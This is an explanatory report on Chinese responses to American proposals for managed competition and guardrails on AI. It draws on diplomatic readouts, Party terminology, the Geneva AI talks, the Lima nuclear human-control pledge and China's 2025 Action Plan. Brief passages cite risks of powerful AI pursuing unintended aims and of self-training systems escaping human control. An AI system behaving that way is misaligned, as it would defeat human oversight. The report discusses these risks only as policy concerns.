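# How Beijing has responded to American proposals for managed competition and guardrails on AI

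## What "managed competition" and "guardrails" mean, and who speaks for Beijing

Managed competition means that rival states accept that they compete and agree on limits to keep the rivalry from becoming conflict. Guardrails are the limits themselves, such as rules of conduct and restrictions on dangerous uses, along with communication channels such as hotlines. American officials began using both terms in diplomacy with China in 2021 and later applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government at first rejected both terms but accepted some talks on AI. In May 2026 it adopted its own formula, "constructive strategic stability", which leaves room for "moderate competition".

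Both terms appear in the *Readout of President Biden's Virtual Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2021), the White House's published summary of a video call on November 15, 2021. According to the White House, the two presidents discussed managing competition responsibly, and Joe Biden spoke of a need for "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from veering into conflict. The Diplomat's commentary *Why Beijing Isn't Interested in Setting Guardrails for China-US Competition* (August 2023) defines a guardrail more fully as a set of rules and principles that both sides have agreed on to keep competition healthy, a definition under which Washington could not create one alone.

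Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, conceded in January 2024 that "managing competition" can feel like an abstract slogan. In a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he explained it through the events of 2023. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States early that year, Beijing had already frozen military contacts and cooperation on drugs and climate. From May onward, Sullivan and several cabinet members met their Chinese counterparts in Vienna, Beijing, Malta and Washington. In November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, where they restarted work against drug trafficking, reopened military communication and announced a dialogue on the risks of AI. Throughout these months, the administration kept its limits on technology sales and on American investment in Chinese technology, and it used the meetings to explain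 those measures rather than loosen them. The United States was offering to make the rivalry less likely to end in a war or a crisis, without competing less hard.

### Guardrails for AI

The simplest guardrail is a hotline that one government can use to warn the other that an AI system has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed such an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Donald Trump and Xi agreed to one later that month.

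A ban on a use, by contrast, restricts both sides in advance, such as a rule that only people, never an AI system, decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. An exchange of testing methods requires less, because each side shows the other how it checks a new model for dangerous abilities and neither has to give anything up. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two governments to trade practices for evaluating advanced models before release.

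Trump's team has kept using the Biden administration's word "guardrails", though with less conviction. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported from the May summit in Beijing that the delegations were discussing guardrails and planned a protocol to keep the strongest models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Bessent also said in the reported interview that keeping the American lead was of the utmost importance, and that Beijing wanted to talk only because of that lead. The Straits Times reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

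### Why AI raised the stakes

Only the United States and China build leading-edge AI in any quantity, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, an essay that applies managed competition to AI, calls them the world's only AI superpowers and sets out what could go wrong between them. Both militaries are using AI to respond to threats faster. That leaves officials less time to catch a false alarm, and a machine's error could start or widen a conflict. The essay also says that automated trading could set off a market crash and that, further ahead, a powerful AI system could pursue aims its makers never intended.

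In late 2026 the strongest models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, measures the gap by performance and puts it at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders.

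The United States also has leverage over AI hardware, because companies train and run leading models on large numbers of specialized chips, and American firms such as Nvidia design the best of them. US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Selling a controlled product requires a license from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. The Biden administration issued the first broad set of these rules in October 2022. Sullivan described them as carefully tailored to chip-making tools, supercomputing and the chips most useful for modernizing a military, and he denied that they were meant to hold anybody back. Chinese leaders have never accepted that description. Ahmed lists the controls among the main pressures on Chinese AI companies.

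Washington treats chip controls as part of the competition and therefore outside the guardrails. Stanciuc noted that Bessent's September 2026 alert proposal left the controls out.

### Set formulations

Chinese officials discuss these subjects in a vocabulary that their leaders choose carefully. It includes set formulations (*tifa*), which are fixed phrases that the leadership approves and whose wording signals policy. The China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) describes such phrases as "always used deliberately, never profligately."

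*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a RAND study, is the fullest recent guide to how the Party debates and announces policy. Party leaders argue over policy in documents that outsiders do not see. Once they settle, they often sum up the decision in one phrase and release it through Party media. Lower officials then show their loyalty by repeating the phrase word for word. In the 1980s a group working on political reform spent two days debating candidate phrases before it agreed on "building a socialist democracy". A small change in wording can reflect a major decision. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the role of markets in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", a change meant to rule out excessive state interference.

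Officials show support for a phrase by repeating it, so their silence is informative too. An official who dislikes a new phrase will rarely attack it, but may not use it. Deng Xiaoping's circle declared in 1978 that peace and development, rather than Mao's "war and revolution", were the theme of the times, but the phrase did not enter a Party Congress report until 1987 because leaders still disagreed. Wang warns against the common shortcut of counting how often a word occurs in one speech. A phrase's position, who introduced it and who has since adopted it are better guides. Many formulations also pair aims that seem to conflict, such as development and security, and officials must pursue both. A phrase that puts "competition" inside "stability" has the same structure.

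Beijing regularly uses two older phrases with Washington. "Win-win cooperation" is its standard term for relations in which both sides gain, and "zero-sum" rivalry is the opposite, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The contrast helps explain why "competition" was an awkward word to offer. In *Why Won't China Admit That It's Competing With the United States?* (Haenle and Wilder 2023), Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University said that Xi regards competition as an American idea, a race in which one runner gets the medal and the other loses. Skeptics interpret "win-win" differently, and the commentary in The Diplomat glosses it as China winning twice.

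Core interests are matters Beijing calls non-negotiable, above all Taiwan, China's political system and its right to develop. The right to develop bears most directly on AI. If it includes advanced technology, then a US limit on chip sales affects a core interest as well as trade.

### Whose words carry weight

*Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) quotes a rule of thumb from Alice Miller, a veteran analyst of Chinese official media, that the authority of a comment depends on the issuer's place in the hierarchy. Xi is at the top, and as general secretary of the Party he has the final say in every policy area. China Focus ranks the report he gives to the Party Congress every five years as the most authoritative document in the system. A readout also reports Xi's words, but it covers a single meeting and is an edited summary, so it shows what Beijing wants on record,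 which may not be everything he said.

A foreign minister would normally rank well below that and explain decisions that others have made. Wang Yi is an exception because he is also a member of the Politburo, the group of senior Party leaders just below its Standing Committee, and runs the office of the foreign affairs commission that Xi chairs. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) gives all three titles in its heading. According to The Diplomat's *When Wang Yi Speaks, It's Not Just China's Foreign Minister Talking* (2026), nobody before him in modern Chinese history had held the three posts at once. Foreign governments used to discount a minister's remarks because a more senior Party official might qualify them, but in Wang's case the only such official is Xi.

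Foreign ministry spokespeople speak for the ministry, so their statements are official but rank below the minister's. They reliably reflect positions Beijing already holds but rarely announce new ones.

In the Party press, the form of an article matters as much as the name of the publication. At the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, editorials rank first and "commentator" articles second, and Wang treats both as views the Central Committee has approved. Articles under certain pen names also carry institutional weight, such as those on foreign affairs by "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China". A similar order seems to hold at other Party outlets, including *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. An article there under an institutional pen name counts for more than one signed by an individual, because the signed article gives one influential person's view and others may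 be circulating. Wang describes these patterns as tendencies rather than fixed rules.

State media vary widely in authority. The news agency Xinhua publishes official texts, which are as authoritative as whoever issued them. The authority of the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreign reporters like to quote, is harder to judge, but its angry editorials are weak evidence of policy. In 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports*, Miller argues that nothing in the *Global Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial paper that does not speak for its parent, the *People's Daily*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* agrees that the paper is commercial but adds that the propaganda system has used it to send deliberately vague signals.

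University scholars do not speak for the government, but some advise it through internal reports and lectures to the leadership, and their ideas can make their way into official policy. Xi announced the goal of a "world-class military" in 2016, and Wang thinks it very likely that the phrase came from air force research done several years earlier. A scholar's proposal on AI may therefore be an early sign of official policy, but it is not an offer from the government.

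### Reading two readouts of one call

Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on April 2, 2024. The White House published its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and the Chinese government published a longer account, which the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024) posted in Chinese and English.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "talks to address AI-related risks" | "dialogue and cooperation" |
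| Technology limits | Necessary for US security, without unduly limiting trade | Measures to suppress China's development |
| Taiwan | Peace and stability across the Strait | The first red line |
| Russia | Concern over Chinese support for its arms industry | An exchange of views on "the Ukraine crisis" |
| What the two sides should manage | The relationship | Differences |

The White House and Chinese texts both include AI talks, military communication, work on narcotics and climate, and coming visits by two American cabinet members. A reader can take these as agreed, since neither government would gain from inventing them. But the texts differ on what the AI talks cover. The White House described talks about risks, while the Chinese text adds cooperation, which could include sharing the technology's benefits.

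Material that appears in only one government's text is usually a position or a grievance. Export Compliance Daily's *Biden, Xi Hold Phone Call, Talk Tech Trade Restrictions* (2024) set the two passages on technology side by side. Both are plainly about the same export controls, though neither government used the term. Only the Chinese version includes Xi's warning, in the language of core interests, that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington deprived it of its right to development. The phrase "win-win cooperation" also appears only there.

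The Chinese text also lists assurances from Biden that the United States seeks no new Cold War, does not support Taiwan independence and does not want to curtail China's development. None of these is in the American readout. Biden may well have given every one, but the difference shows that Beijing wanted them on record and that the White House chose not to repeat them that day.

Neither government's text contains "guardrails" or even "competition", although the White House had written of the need to "responsibly manage competition" after Sullivan met Wang Yi that January. "Competition" was still in use around the time of the call, when Semafor's *Biden, Xi speak for first time in months* quoted the line "Intense competition requires intense diplomacy". Neither text names a particular AI risk or gives a date for the talks. According to Daily Maverick (2024), an American official told reporters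 that the AI meetings would begin in the coming weeks.

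## Refusing the words while accepting some AI talks, 2021 to 2024

By that call in April 2024, Chinese officials had been objecting to "competition" for more than two years and to "guardrails" for at least one. In the same period they signed an international declaration on AI risk and prepared for talks with American officials on AI. In November 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

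### Competition as a fact and as a definition

On November 11, 2021, four days before the video call in which Biden asked for guardrails, Sullivan said in a speech that the United States would compete vigorously with China, including in technology, but that this need not end in conflict. The next day, a television reporter asked Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about the speech. Competition "does exist in international relations", Wang replied, but it should be healthy, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2021* (2021). He said China opposes competition in which a country forces its own rules on others, interferes in their internal affairs or restricts their development. Defining US-China relations by competition, he added, "contravenes the reality of bilateral relations".

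Wang thus accepted that the two countries compete but rejected competition as the definition of their relationship. Xi offered a different definition on the video call. According to the ministry's later summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), he proposed three principles: mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. Chinese officials repeated them in nearly every later reply to the American formula.

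Mao Ning, another spokesperson, made the same distinction on February 8, 2023. The night before, Biden had said in his State of the Union address that he sought "competition, not conflict", a few days after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. In China Daily's *Objective US perception of China urged*, Mao says that China "does not shy away or flinch from competition" but opposes defining the whole relationship "as competition alone". The translation in AP's report (2023) is "in terms of competition", without "alone", which leaves less room for competition as one part of the relationship.

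Xi went further than his spokespeople. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Blinken in Beijing* (2023), he told US Secretary of State Antony Blinken on June 19, 2023, that major-country competition "does not represent the trend of the times" and could not solve America's own problems. Claims about "the times" matter in Party language. Xi was judging the whole era, and his word outranks that of any spokesperson who concedes that competition exists. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken's meetings in Beijing* describes a division of labor during the visit, in which Wang Yi blamed Washington for the state of relations and Xi played the statesman.

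The spokespeople's wording hardly changed over the following year. In March 2024 the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, said the two countries would very likely be "systemic rivals" well into the next decade. Lin Jian, a new spokesperson, replied on March 18 that the relationship should not be a zero-sum game in which one side outcompetes the other. Asia News Network's *Beijing opposes Burns' definition of Sino-US relationship as competitive* (2024) reports that the ministry again objected to defining the relationship as competitive and to using competition as an excuse to limit China's development.

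Wang Yi met Sullivan near Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024. In the Chinese readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), Wang insists that the countries treat each other as equals and that neither act "from a position of strength". The word "competition" appears only in the passage on Sullivan, who reportedly agreed that competition should be "healthy and fair". Wang Wenbin had set "healthy" as a condition in 2021, so Beijing was putting on record that an American official had accepted it. The White House readout of the meeting includes neither that remark nor the word "competition".

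Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives a fuller account of what Wang told Sullivan in private in *China Rejects US Theory of Great Power Competition* (2024). He writes that the competitive framing was second only to Taiwan among the subjects Wang raised in August. In earlier meetings, Wang had said China could not cooperate with a government convinced it must prevail in a struggle to "win the 21st century". An American official described the framing as "a really hard jump for the Chinese". Xi, who also met Sullivan that month, told him the two countries first had to settle whether they were "rivals or partners". Kulacki is critical of American policy, and for the earlier meetings he relies on a reporter's conversation with a US official, but his account agrees with what Xi told Blinken in public.

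### The case against guardrails

Qin Gang, then foreign minister, gave the fullest official rejection of guardrails on March 7, 2023, when an NBC reporter asked him whether a healthy relationship was still possible. A bilingual transcript, *秦刚外长记者会全文在这里* (Qin, 2023), shows that he was harsher in Chinese than in the official English. He compared the two countries to runners in an Olympic race. One runner tries to trip or injure the other in the English version, while in the Chinese that runner would even like to see the other in the Paralympics.

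Qin then addressed the American wish to "establish guardrails" and avoid conflict. In the English text, he said this meant "that China should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked". The Chinese text uses a stock phrase for someone who neither hits back when struck nor answers back when cursed. Qin said China could not do that. He warned that if the United States did not "hit the brake", no number of guardrails would keep the relationship from going off the road.

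Other officials and outside commentators supplied the parts of the argument that Qin left out. In full, it has four steps:

1. If China accepts that the relationship is a competition, it accepts tariffs and export controls as normal moves in a contest.
2. Guardrails make those moves safer for the United States, the stronger side, because China has promised in advance to keep its reaction within limits.
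3. Without guardrails, Washington cannot be sure how China will react, so it acts more cautiously.
4. China should therefore refuse both the label and the guardrails.

Wang Wenbin stated the objection to the label most bluntly on September 1, 2023, when he said that the American tariff, trade, technology and chip "wars" were containment carried out in the name of competition, as Prensa Latina's *China rejects US restraint policy in name of competition* reports. American speeches offer some support for this. In his State of the Union address, Biden tied investment in American innovation to industries that China's government was "intent on dominating". But Washington justified the chip controls on national security grounds, and it did not need China to agree to any label to impose them. In Lima in November 2024, Sullivan defended the controls as covering a very small fraction of trade, according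 to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). By refusing the word for three years, China denied Washington its endorsement of American policy, but the controls stayed in place.

The claim that guardrails favor the stronger side has better evidence behind it. The argument is about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences. The Diplomat's 2023 commentary gives the example of sanctions, which Washington could increase while the guardrails kept it out of a conflict. Sullivan's account of 2023 fits that description, since the Biden administration reopened talks without loosening its technology limits. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that before the first AI talks in May 2024, American officials stressed that US policies would not be up for negotiation.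 Guardrails on those terms would have protected the policy that Beijing most wanted to change.

Qin's description fits a general promise of calm much better than it fits a hotline or a ban. If a warning system fails or two aircraft collide, a working hotline helps both governments, and perhaps helps the weaker one more because it has more to lose from a war. A limit on a particular use of AI also restrains the stronger side as much as the weaker.

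No Chinese official made the deterrence argument in the statements above. Sullivan attributed something like it to Beijing in July 2023, when he said that China seemed to think relations would be safer "unbuckled". According to the commentary in The Diplomat, the reasoning is that without agreed rules, Washington cannot read China's intentions over Taiwan and has to be careful. That caution might bring China fewer sanctions and looser containment, and China also keeps the advantage of surprise.

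The 15 months without high-level military communication offer a rough test of whether silence protected Beijing. According to the United States Institute of Peace, communication stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two leaders agreed to restore it in November 2023. In between, the United States issued its first broad chip controls and shot down the balloon. It also told Congress that it would offer $80 million to finance arms for Taiwan, through a program that normally serves sovereign states, as Liang (2024) notes in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. Nobody can know what Washington would have done with the channels open, but the sanctions did not ease. Beijing agreed to reopen the channels only three months after the commentary had called guardrails a dead end, and it had little reason to do so if it believed that silence protected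 it.

Pride may explain more of the refusal than deterrence does. The same commentary notes that the United States had sanctioned Li Shangfu, China's defense minister in 2023, for buying Russian weapons. Beijing refused to let him meet his American counterpart while the sanctions stood. The commentary also argues that a firm line toward Washington pleased nationalists at home when the economy was weak.

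In June 2023, Paul Haenle, a former White House China director, told Wilder that the two of them could name a dozen ways in which Beijing was competing "quite intensively", and asked why it would not admit this. China had responded to the balloon's destruction and visits to Taiwan with countermeasures, and that summer it answered American chip restrictions by curbing exports of rare metals. Wilder attributed the refusal to China's own version of exceptionalism, in which it presents itself as a 5,000-year-old civilization whose model lets every country gain.

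Haenle's complaint is a fair description of Xi but less fair to the spokespeople, who did admit that the countries compete. The weakness in their position is how they used the word "healthy". They counted American chip controls as containment, but in none of the statements above did they hold China's own trade curbs to the same standard. Beijing was claiming the right to decide which competition counts as legitimate, as Washington did when it declared its own controls non-negotiable.

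### Bletchley and Geneva

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2, 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening session, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appeared on the same stage. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) reports that Wu also attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, and that nobody publicly acknowledged his attendance at the time.

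China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of systems that do not act as intended, and that developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for testing them. Governments made only light commitments, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The declaration has no inspections, deadlines or banned uses, and it does not contain the words "competition" or "guardrails".

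Raimondo and Wu described this cooperation differently. Raimondo said that countries could look for global solutions "even as nations compete vigorously". Wu said that all countries, whatever their size, have "equal rights to develop and use AI", as quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). His delegation also asked for more representation of developing countries and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). The declaration has passages on the digital divide and the development gap, so Beijing could sign it without conceding either point. Hall and Ray suspect that so many governments could agree more easily on distant, loosely defined dangers than on present harms such as election disinformation. China and the United States both took part in the follow-up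 summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The bilateral talks that Biden and Xi had announced at Woodside took six months to arrange. When Blinken and Wang Yi met in Beijing in April 2024, they agreed to hold a first session, which took place in Geneva on May 14.

The two governments chose different kinds of officials to lead their delegations. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, which included the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the export controls. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the Party's foreign affairs office and from the ministries and agencies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry. Neither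 government listed its defense ministry. Beijing's choice of an America specialist suggests that it considered the meeting as much a part of its relations with Washington as a technical exchange.

Both sides had low expectations. A senior White House official said beforehand that the talks would cover AI risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would lay groundwork rather than seek a major deal, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. At the talks, the Americans described their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called open communication about AI risk an important part of "responsibly managing competition".

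The Chinese readout has no such phrase. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024) translates the version that Yang's department posted on WeChat, in which China calls for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and states a "stern stance" against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The shorter English account on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), includes both points. Both governments described the exchange as constructive.

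Beijing wanted more from the meeting than its readout shows. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology sales and suggested joint research and development projects. The Americans had ruled out reversing the limits in advance, and according to the article they were likely to keep resisting joint projects because AI has military uses. The meeting ended without a joint statement or any decision.

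In August, Wang Yi and Sullivan agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese readout. The White House mentioned only next steps on AI safety and risk, and neither text gave a date for a second round. The governments' accounts of the Lima summit that November refer back to a constructive dialogue on AI but mention no second session. In May 2026 Trump and Xi had to agree again to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

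### The suspension of arms control talks

A week after the Geneva talks, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the two governments could not separate AI from the rest of their relationship. Beijing gave an example in a related field two months later, when Lin Jian announced on July 17, 2024, that China would "hold off" on a new round of consultations with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation.

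Lin attributed the halt in nuclear talks to American arms sales to Taiwan. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that the ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and held the United States fully responsible. Liang lists four packages that Washington had approved since December 2023, worth a little over $1 billion in total. Biden had also signed a law in April 2024 that included $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. Lin said China was still willing to communicate if the United States respected China's core interests and created the necessary conditions. Matthew Miller, the State Department spokesperson, replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability" and increased the risk of an arms race.

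The talks had been going badly before the summer. The two sides had met once, in Washington on November 6, 2023, when Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, met Mallory Stewart of the State Department. The Americans hoped to learn more about China's nuclear forces, but a senior US official complained afterward that they had learned nothing new. In January, SpaceWar reported, a White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risk, but the two sides did not meet again.

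In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) therefore considers reasons other than Taiwan for the suspension. Lin had mentioned other American actions that damaged trust, and Kulacki thinks these included the label "strategic competitor", the technology restrictions and greater military activity near China. He describes an unofficial meeting of nuclear experts in Shanghai in early 2024, after which one longtime Chinese participant said that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. The Chinese experts' views reached senior officials, and Kulacki thinks it highly likely that they influenced the decision to suspend talks.

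The arms sales probably determined when Beijing announced the suspension, but they do not explain why Beijing had left American proposals unanswered since the winter. A simpler reason for its reluctance is that China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, and so has more to lose from revealing how many it has and where they are. RSIS cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads against 3,708 American ones.

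Beijing did not close every channel over Taiwan. The Geneva AI talks went ahead three weeks after Biden signed the Taiwan financing. In August, six weeks after suspending the arms control talks, China agreed in principle to another AI round and to a call between military commanders. Washington particularly wanted the channels that Beijing did close over Taiwan, the military ones in 2022 and the arms control talks in 2024, so closing them penalized Washington. Beijing may have kept the AI talks because it still hoped to use them to discuss chip controls. They may also have been too minor to be worth suspending. Washington also let a dispute interrupt diplomacy when Blinken canceled a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of a Chinese balloon over the United States.

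### Human control of nuclear weapons at Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. Trump had won the American election earlier that month. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has one new sentence on AI, in which both presidents endorse keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

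The Chinese government published the same commitment. Its main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), includes the nuclear sentence and a line on using AI for good. It leaves out the American text's points about addressing the risks of AI systems and developing military AI prudently. Both appear in the spokesperson's longer overview, which the ministry posted a few hours later. Beijing therefore agreed to all three points but put only the nuclear one in the account most people would read.

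The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to match it. China had not done so before Lima, and it had stayed out of American-backed declarations on military AI. According to USIP, the Lima statement was the first of its kind from China. When reporters asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside, and that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making.

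The promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control was easy to make. Sullivan himself said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to an AI system. He worried more that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on anything in either field. The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not mention the systems that detect an attack or advise a leader on how to respond. It does not define human control, and neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance. It was valuable mostly as a precedent, because Beijing had accepted a specific limit on a military use of AI, which it had not done at Bletchley or Geneva.

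Sullivan called the statement a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety, but said that he was not predicting further steps and that the incoming administration had given no assurances about it. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether more talks or action would follow.

Xi also used the word "guardrails" at Lima, but he applied it to four red lines that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. He called them "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* notes that the Chinese text was unusually direct in attributing remarks to Xi, even using "I", and that parts of it may come straight from his speech. China drew these lines by itself, and they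 required restraint only from Washington, unlike guardrails in the American sense. Because they included the right to development, they could also cover chip controls.

The two governments came closer to a shared wording on "competition". Both readouts include "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship", which the Chinese text lists among seven common understandings that the presidents reaffirmed. The phrase treats competition as one part of the relationship, as Mao Ning had asked in February 2023, but keeps the American verb "managing". Xi's broader view had not changed. He told Biden at the same meeting that major-country competition "should not be the underlying logic of the times".

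## July 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan

On July 26, 2025, eight months after Biden and Xi met in Lima, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the conference published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Trump was president by then, and the United States and China had not held a second round of AI talks. The Action Plan does not propose one. It addresses all countries, especially developing ones, and draws on two texts that China had already presented internationally.

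### The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 UN resolution

Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Wu Zhaohui promoted at Bletchley, came out a year after the first broad American chip controls and reflects them. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. One sentence urges all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI, and another asks developers to keep AI under human control. The Initiative also supports discussion at the United Nations of an international institution to govern AI.

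On July 1, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on capacity building, which means help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to develop and use AI. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that the adoption was unanimous and that more than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is much milder than the 2023 Initiative and covers only non-military AI. It calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" rather than condemning coercive measures, and it encourages technology transfer on "mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to refuse. It also refers repeatedly to human rights, a phrase that appears in neither the Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan.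 The resolution does not bind governments, but Beijing had now sponsored a text on AI that Washington let pass.

### The 13 points

Six of the 13 points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, official English text) concern building AI and spreading its use. Points 1 to 3 encourage governments and companies to build digital infrastructure faster, cooperate on research and bring AI into factories, farms, hospitals and schools. Point 4 covers clean power, data centers, a "unified computing power standard system" and help for developing countries. Point 7 proposes joint standards for the energy and water that AI uses. Point 9 would make public services early users of AI, with regular safety assessments.

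Point 5 of the Action Plan concerns open-source AI, in which developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documents and safety guidelines for participants. It limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources but does not define the term, so Washington and Beijing could each apply the "sensitive" label to whatever they wanted to withhold, including advanced American chips in Washington's case.

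Point 6 treats data similarly, combining the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" with data security and suggesting a global platform for sharing data, without naming anyone to run it. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* (2025), Iria Puyosa writes that calls for "secure" data flows in Chinese policy often indicate a desire to keep data under state control.

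Point 8 supports the main international bodies that set technical standards, including the International Telecommunication Union, and gives industry a large role in the work. Standards have commercial value because a company whose product already meets the international standard can sell it abroad without redesigning it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standards work in the United States, translated the plan for its members. ANSI's notice, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), describes China's ambition to shape global AI governance amid growing technological competition.

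Only point 10 of the plan is wholly about safety. Governments would use a testing and evaluation system to assess the risks of AI systems, and would explore sorting them into tiers, presumably with stricter rules for the riskier ones. Countries would share information about threats and develop emergency responses. The plan also calls for ways to trace how people use AI services, to prevent misuse, and for more research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The clause on threats comes closest to the alert system that Bessent proposed 14 months later, but it does not specify what counts as a threat or which government should warn which.

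Point 10 also doesn't identify any particular danger. At Bletchley, China had endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm and loss of control, and Chinese speakers in Shanghai were just as direct. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organization, reports that Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated research academy, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It also reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. The plan's vagueness therefore cannot come from a lack of Chinese concern about these dangers.

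In point 11, the Global AI Governance Action Plan names the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and supports two new UN bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024. The UN suits Beijing because every country has one vote in the General Assembly and most members are developing countries. Kenton Thibaut, another of the Atlantic Council's specialists, describes years of quiet Chinese work to build voting coalitions there.

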